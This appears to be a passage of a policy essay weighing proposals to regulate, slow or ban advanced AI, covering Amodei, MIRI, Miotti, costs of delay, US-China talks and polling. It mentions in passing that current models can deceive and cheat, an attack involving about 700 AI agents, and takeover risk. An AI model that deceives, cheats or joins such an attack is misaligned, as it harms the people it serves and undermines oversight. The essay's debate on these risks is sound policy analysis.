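James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote *Rules for Robots* during the 2023 debate in Congress. He found that most AI proposals lacked evidence both that the danger was real and that the remedy would work. He uses a phrase from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, "Ready! Fire! Aim!", to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem or know that it exists. But he accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and markets fail badly.

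He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", a philosopher's term for letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss justify almost any demand. An unarmed mugger could threaten to destroy a billion worlds unless you hand over your wallet, and simple arithmetic might favor paying. The warning applies to anyone who would shut down an industry over a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to someone who believes Christiano's 10 percent, which is higher than the risks people routinely insure against. Broughel could fairly reply that nobody has tested the method behind that 10 percent.

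Amodei now agrees with part of this. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous models, including how to prevent deception. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. On this view, a year of delay is far more useful now than it was three years ago, so acting early isn't always better.

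Amodei's view of which measures are sufficient has also shifted. In June he wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had mostly pushed for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws and data collection, and that these "are not enough". By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

The case against waiting longer is that the decisive evidence might arrive too late to use. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment would even detect when things started to go wrong. Sceptics can respond to this concern by stating in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor partly do this by trying to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty, so they and the advocates of a slowdown have good reason to support the same data collection.

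### Ban, slow down or prepare

People who accept the danger still disagree about the remedy. Miotti and MIRI want to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI expects that building it with methods like today's would lead to human extinction, because such a system would very probably pursue goals, and those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. One supporter of a ban calls it the "common-sense response" to such a risk in a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

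The best-known text on prohibiting superintelligence is a 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* prints in full. Its signatories would lift the ban only after "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement gives no number for either condition. Even if nine-tenths of researchers agreed that development was safe, that might not reassure anybody while the other tenth thought superintelligence would kill everyone. The ban could therefore be permanent in practice.

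*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) cites the ozone layer as a precedent, using satellite images of the ozone hole, which grew and then stabilised after countries acted together under a treaty. The treaty worked partly because a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could soon sell substitutes. Frontier AI companies are also few. However, no obvious substitute would give them everything they hope to gain from superintelligence, although specialised systems could provide many of the medical benefits.

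Superintelligence is harder to define in law than the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because the traits lawmakers associate with it come in degrees, while a chemist can test a gas for chlorine. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government replied that this wasn't the right approach.

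Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, powerful AI would have great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore mostly about whether researchers can solve the control problem in the time a slowdown would give them.

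People who want to slow down differ widely on how much time they want to gain. Amodei speaks of an extra year or two. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project, would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026). If the control problem takes five years to solve, only the longer period would be enough.

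Narayanan and Kapoor reject all drastic limits, arguing that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, if a rule left only three companies with powerful models, every hospital and power company would depend on those three. Their argument is strong against a permanent ban, because the world would lose the benefits for as long as the ban lasted. It is much weaker against a 60- to 90-day wait, which a legislature could repeal and which would delay the benefits by a few months if it proved needless. Better defences also take time to build, so a slower pace would help Narayanan and Kapoor's programme too.

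### What a slowdown would cost

The worst harm from regulating early may be that people die waiting for a cure. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to improve safety to make up for the lives lost by waiting. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a rule that delays it by a year would result in about six million deaths that AI would have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the rule would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the rule would have to cut that chance by about 0.4 points.

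Someone who shares Christiano's fears would readily accept that trade, even if a takeover killed only half of humanity and the necessary cuts in risk were therefore twice as large, but someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.075 percent would refuse it. The calculation also assumes that researchers learn enough during the year to reduce the risk. If they learned nothing, the delay would lead to the same number of deaths without preventing any.

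The real number is probably lower than six million, because doctors and chemists would keep the models they already use while the search for better ones slowed. A cap on research compute could even leave more compute for them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making AI more capable from 64 to 15 percent, so the share left for everything else, including customers, rises from 36 to 85 percent, or 2.4-fold.

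Faster drug approval could also make up for lost time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration to approve AI-discovered drugs faster. If reform cut a year from trials and paperwork, it could offset a year's delay in the models for any drug that needed both the models and approval.

Early regulation would set back mathematics and computer science more than medicine. They rely less on slow experiments, so better models speed them up almost at once. But few lives depend on when a theorem is proved, and existing models already produce results faster than people can absorb them.

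### Who gains power from the rules

Regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but complains that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does what it wants the law to require of its rivals. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, because he expects people who do the same work as a company's staff for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001.

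Karpf argues against self-regulation and proposes tougher government enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Whether a rule favours big companies depends on its design. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 2 percent for one with $500 million. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, although start-ups dispute that exemptions spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. A cap on research compute that applies only to the leading companies favours smaller rivals, because it lets them catch up.

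Officials could abuse their power too. An agency that can stop a company from training a model could favour the president's friends, or exempt the army and the intelligence services while restricting everyone else. The ratio of machine to human work would then keep rising in the part of society that already controls the weapons. A law can reduce this danger by covering the government's own projects, allowing quick appeals to a court, and expiring unless the legislature renews it.

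Competition law creates a different problem for companies that want to slow down voluntarily. Rivals that agree to limit what they produce look like a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute largely removes the problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its competitors. Competition law is therefore a better argument for binding rules than against them, as long as lawmakers don't give companies general permission to discuss prices and release dates.

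### Competition with China

If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the first superintelligence might be Chinese. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that this risk made slowing down practically impossible. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised that position for ruling out most remedies on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. He agreed with Amodei about restricting chip exports but thought Amodei's adversarial view of China would lead to bad outcomes.

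Anthropic continues to argue that democracies must lead, because the leaders will shape the rules and norms for AI. Democracies also have a large advantage in computing power. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security for the company, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap, and urged Congress to keep restricting that access (Chhabra, 2025).

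A country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a while without being overtaken. If it has a one-year lead and halves its pace while its rival continues at full speed, the rival needs two years to catch up, which gives the leader's researchers an extra year to study its advances. Export controls that slow the rival would give them more time. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the lead, and the real lead could be much shorter than a year if the rival can steal what it lacks.

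Christiano's main argument is that if a company built something dangerous and then held it back, a foreign government could steal it and race ahead, so slowing down would become hardest just when it mattered most. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that they could have taken most of the companies' algorithmic work. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least months and perhaps a year. He admits that few people share this view. It reverses the usual argument, because China could steal any improvement that a poorly guarded laboratory makes.

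*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that the competition rests on a mistake about what the winner would get, and that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A simple game shows how much depends on whether leaders believe this. Each country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If racing alone is worth 6, because the winner probably can't control what it builds, holding back is the better choice whenever the other country is more than one-third likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 15, because the winner expects to rule the world, racing is better whatever the other country does.

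Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control would therefore make a treaty easier to reach, as would inspections that raise each government's confidence in the other, even if the two governments dislike each other.

### What the talks produced

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. President Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, where Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

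Reports differ on the wording of Trump's next sentence. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has the same wording. But Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". In the first version, his objection would apply to a strict American law, while in the second it might apply only to international rules. In both, he objects to anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

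Trump's reason is largely competition with China, and he accepts some controls that help the US compete. A few days before the speech, his administration moved to stop data centres in several other countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced American chips.

Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged its wider use, so his remarks don't indicate that China plans to slow down. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI.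 Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this commitment.

A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI. The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI safety. They don't yet give an American regulator reason to assume that China would match a slowdown.

### Is the ratio the wrong target?

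A critic could accept all six claims and still object to regulating by a machine-to-human ratio. People fear machines having power over them, and power comes from access to weapons, money, networks and positions of authority. On this view, a law should regulate what AI systems can access and who can overrule them, regardless of how intelligent they are compared with people.

The Hugging Face attack supports the critic's argument. About 700 agents took part, roughly 1 in 47,000 of the agents that the world's new AI chips could run by the end of 2027, on the lower estimate. That is too few to change any ratio for the whole economy. Rules on network access and incident reporting would have been far more useful.

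But a rule on harm or human control can also miss dangers that a ratio would reveal:

| Situation | Rule on harm or human control | Rule on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents get control of a power grid | Catches it | Misses it |
| A ruler replaces police commanders with one AI system | Catches it, if courts can enforce the rule | Misses it |
| A laboratory's machine research effort grows from 1 to 5 times that of its staff, with no accidents | Misses it | Catches it |
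| Every decision still has a human signature, but each official signs 50 times as many | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| A company could switch millions of agents from customer service to AI research overnight | Misses it | Catches it, if regulators count capacity |

A rule on harm usually takes effect after the harm. Liability can deter companies beforehand, but only up to what they can pay. If a company worth $500 billion risks causing $5 trillion in damage, its owners stand to lose at most a tenth of the cost. A rule on human control applies earlier, though a company can satisfy it on paper by appointing an official who approves everything.

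The ratio of machine to human intelligence can rise for harmless reasons, such as millions of agents translating film subtitles, so it would make little sense to punish a company for a high ratio. Regulators would do better to use the ratio to decide when to begin closer supervision. Rules about access and human control should govern what the systems may do at every ratio, because a single badly placed agent can do serious damage.

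### What the public wants

In polls, Americans mostly favour more regulation. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of US adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

That question doesn't mention any downside. Gallup included one in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition with China. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because the question combined safety with data security, some of the 80 percent may have been concerned about their personal data rather than an AI takeover.

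In a Future of Life Institute survey in the autumn of 2025, 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. The result is weaker evidence of support for a ban than it looks, because the institute campaigns for one and "until proven safe" is easy to agree with. Someone who wants a few extra months of testing could give the same answer as someone who wants superintelligence outlawed permanently.

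All three polls predate the events of 2026, and none asked people to choose between a waiting period, a compute cap and a ban. The polls suggest that voters would tolerate slower progress in general, but it is much less clear how voters would feel about a particular rule that delayed a cancer drug or let a Chinese company take the lead.
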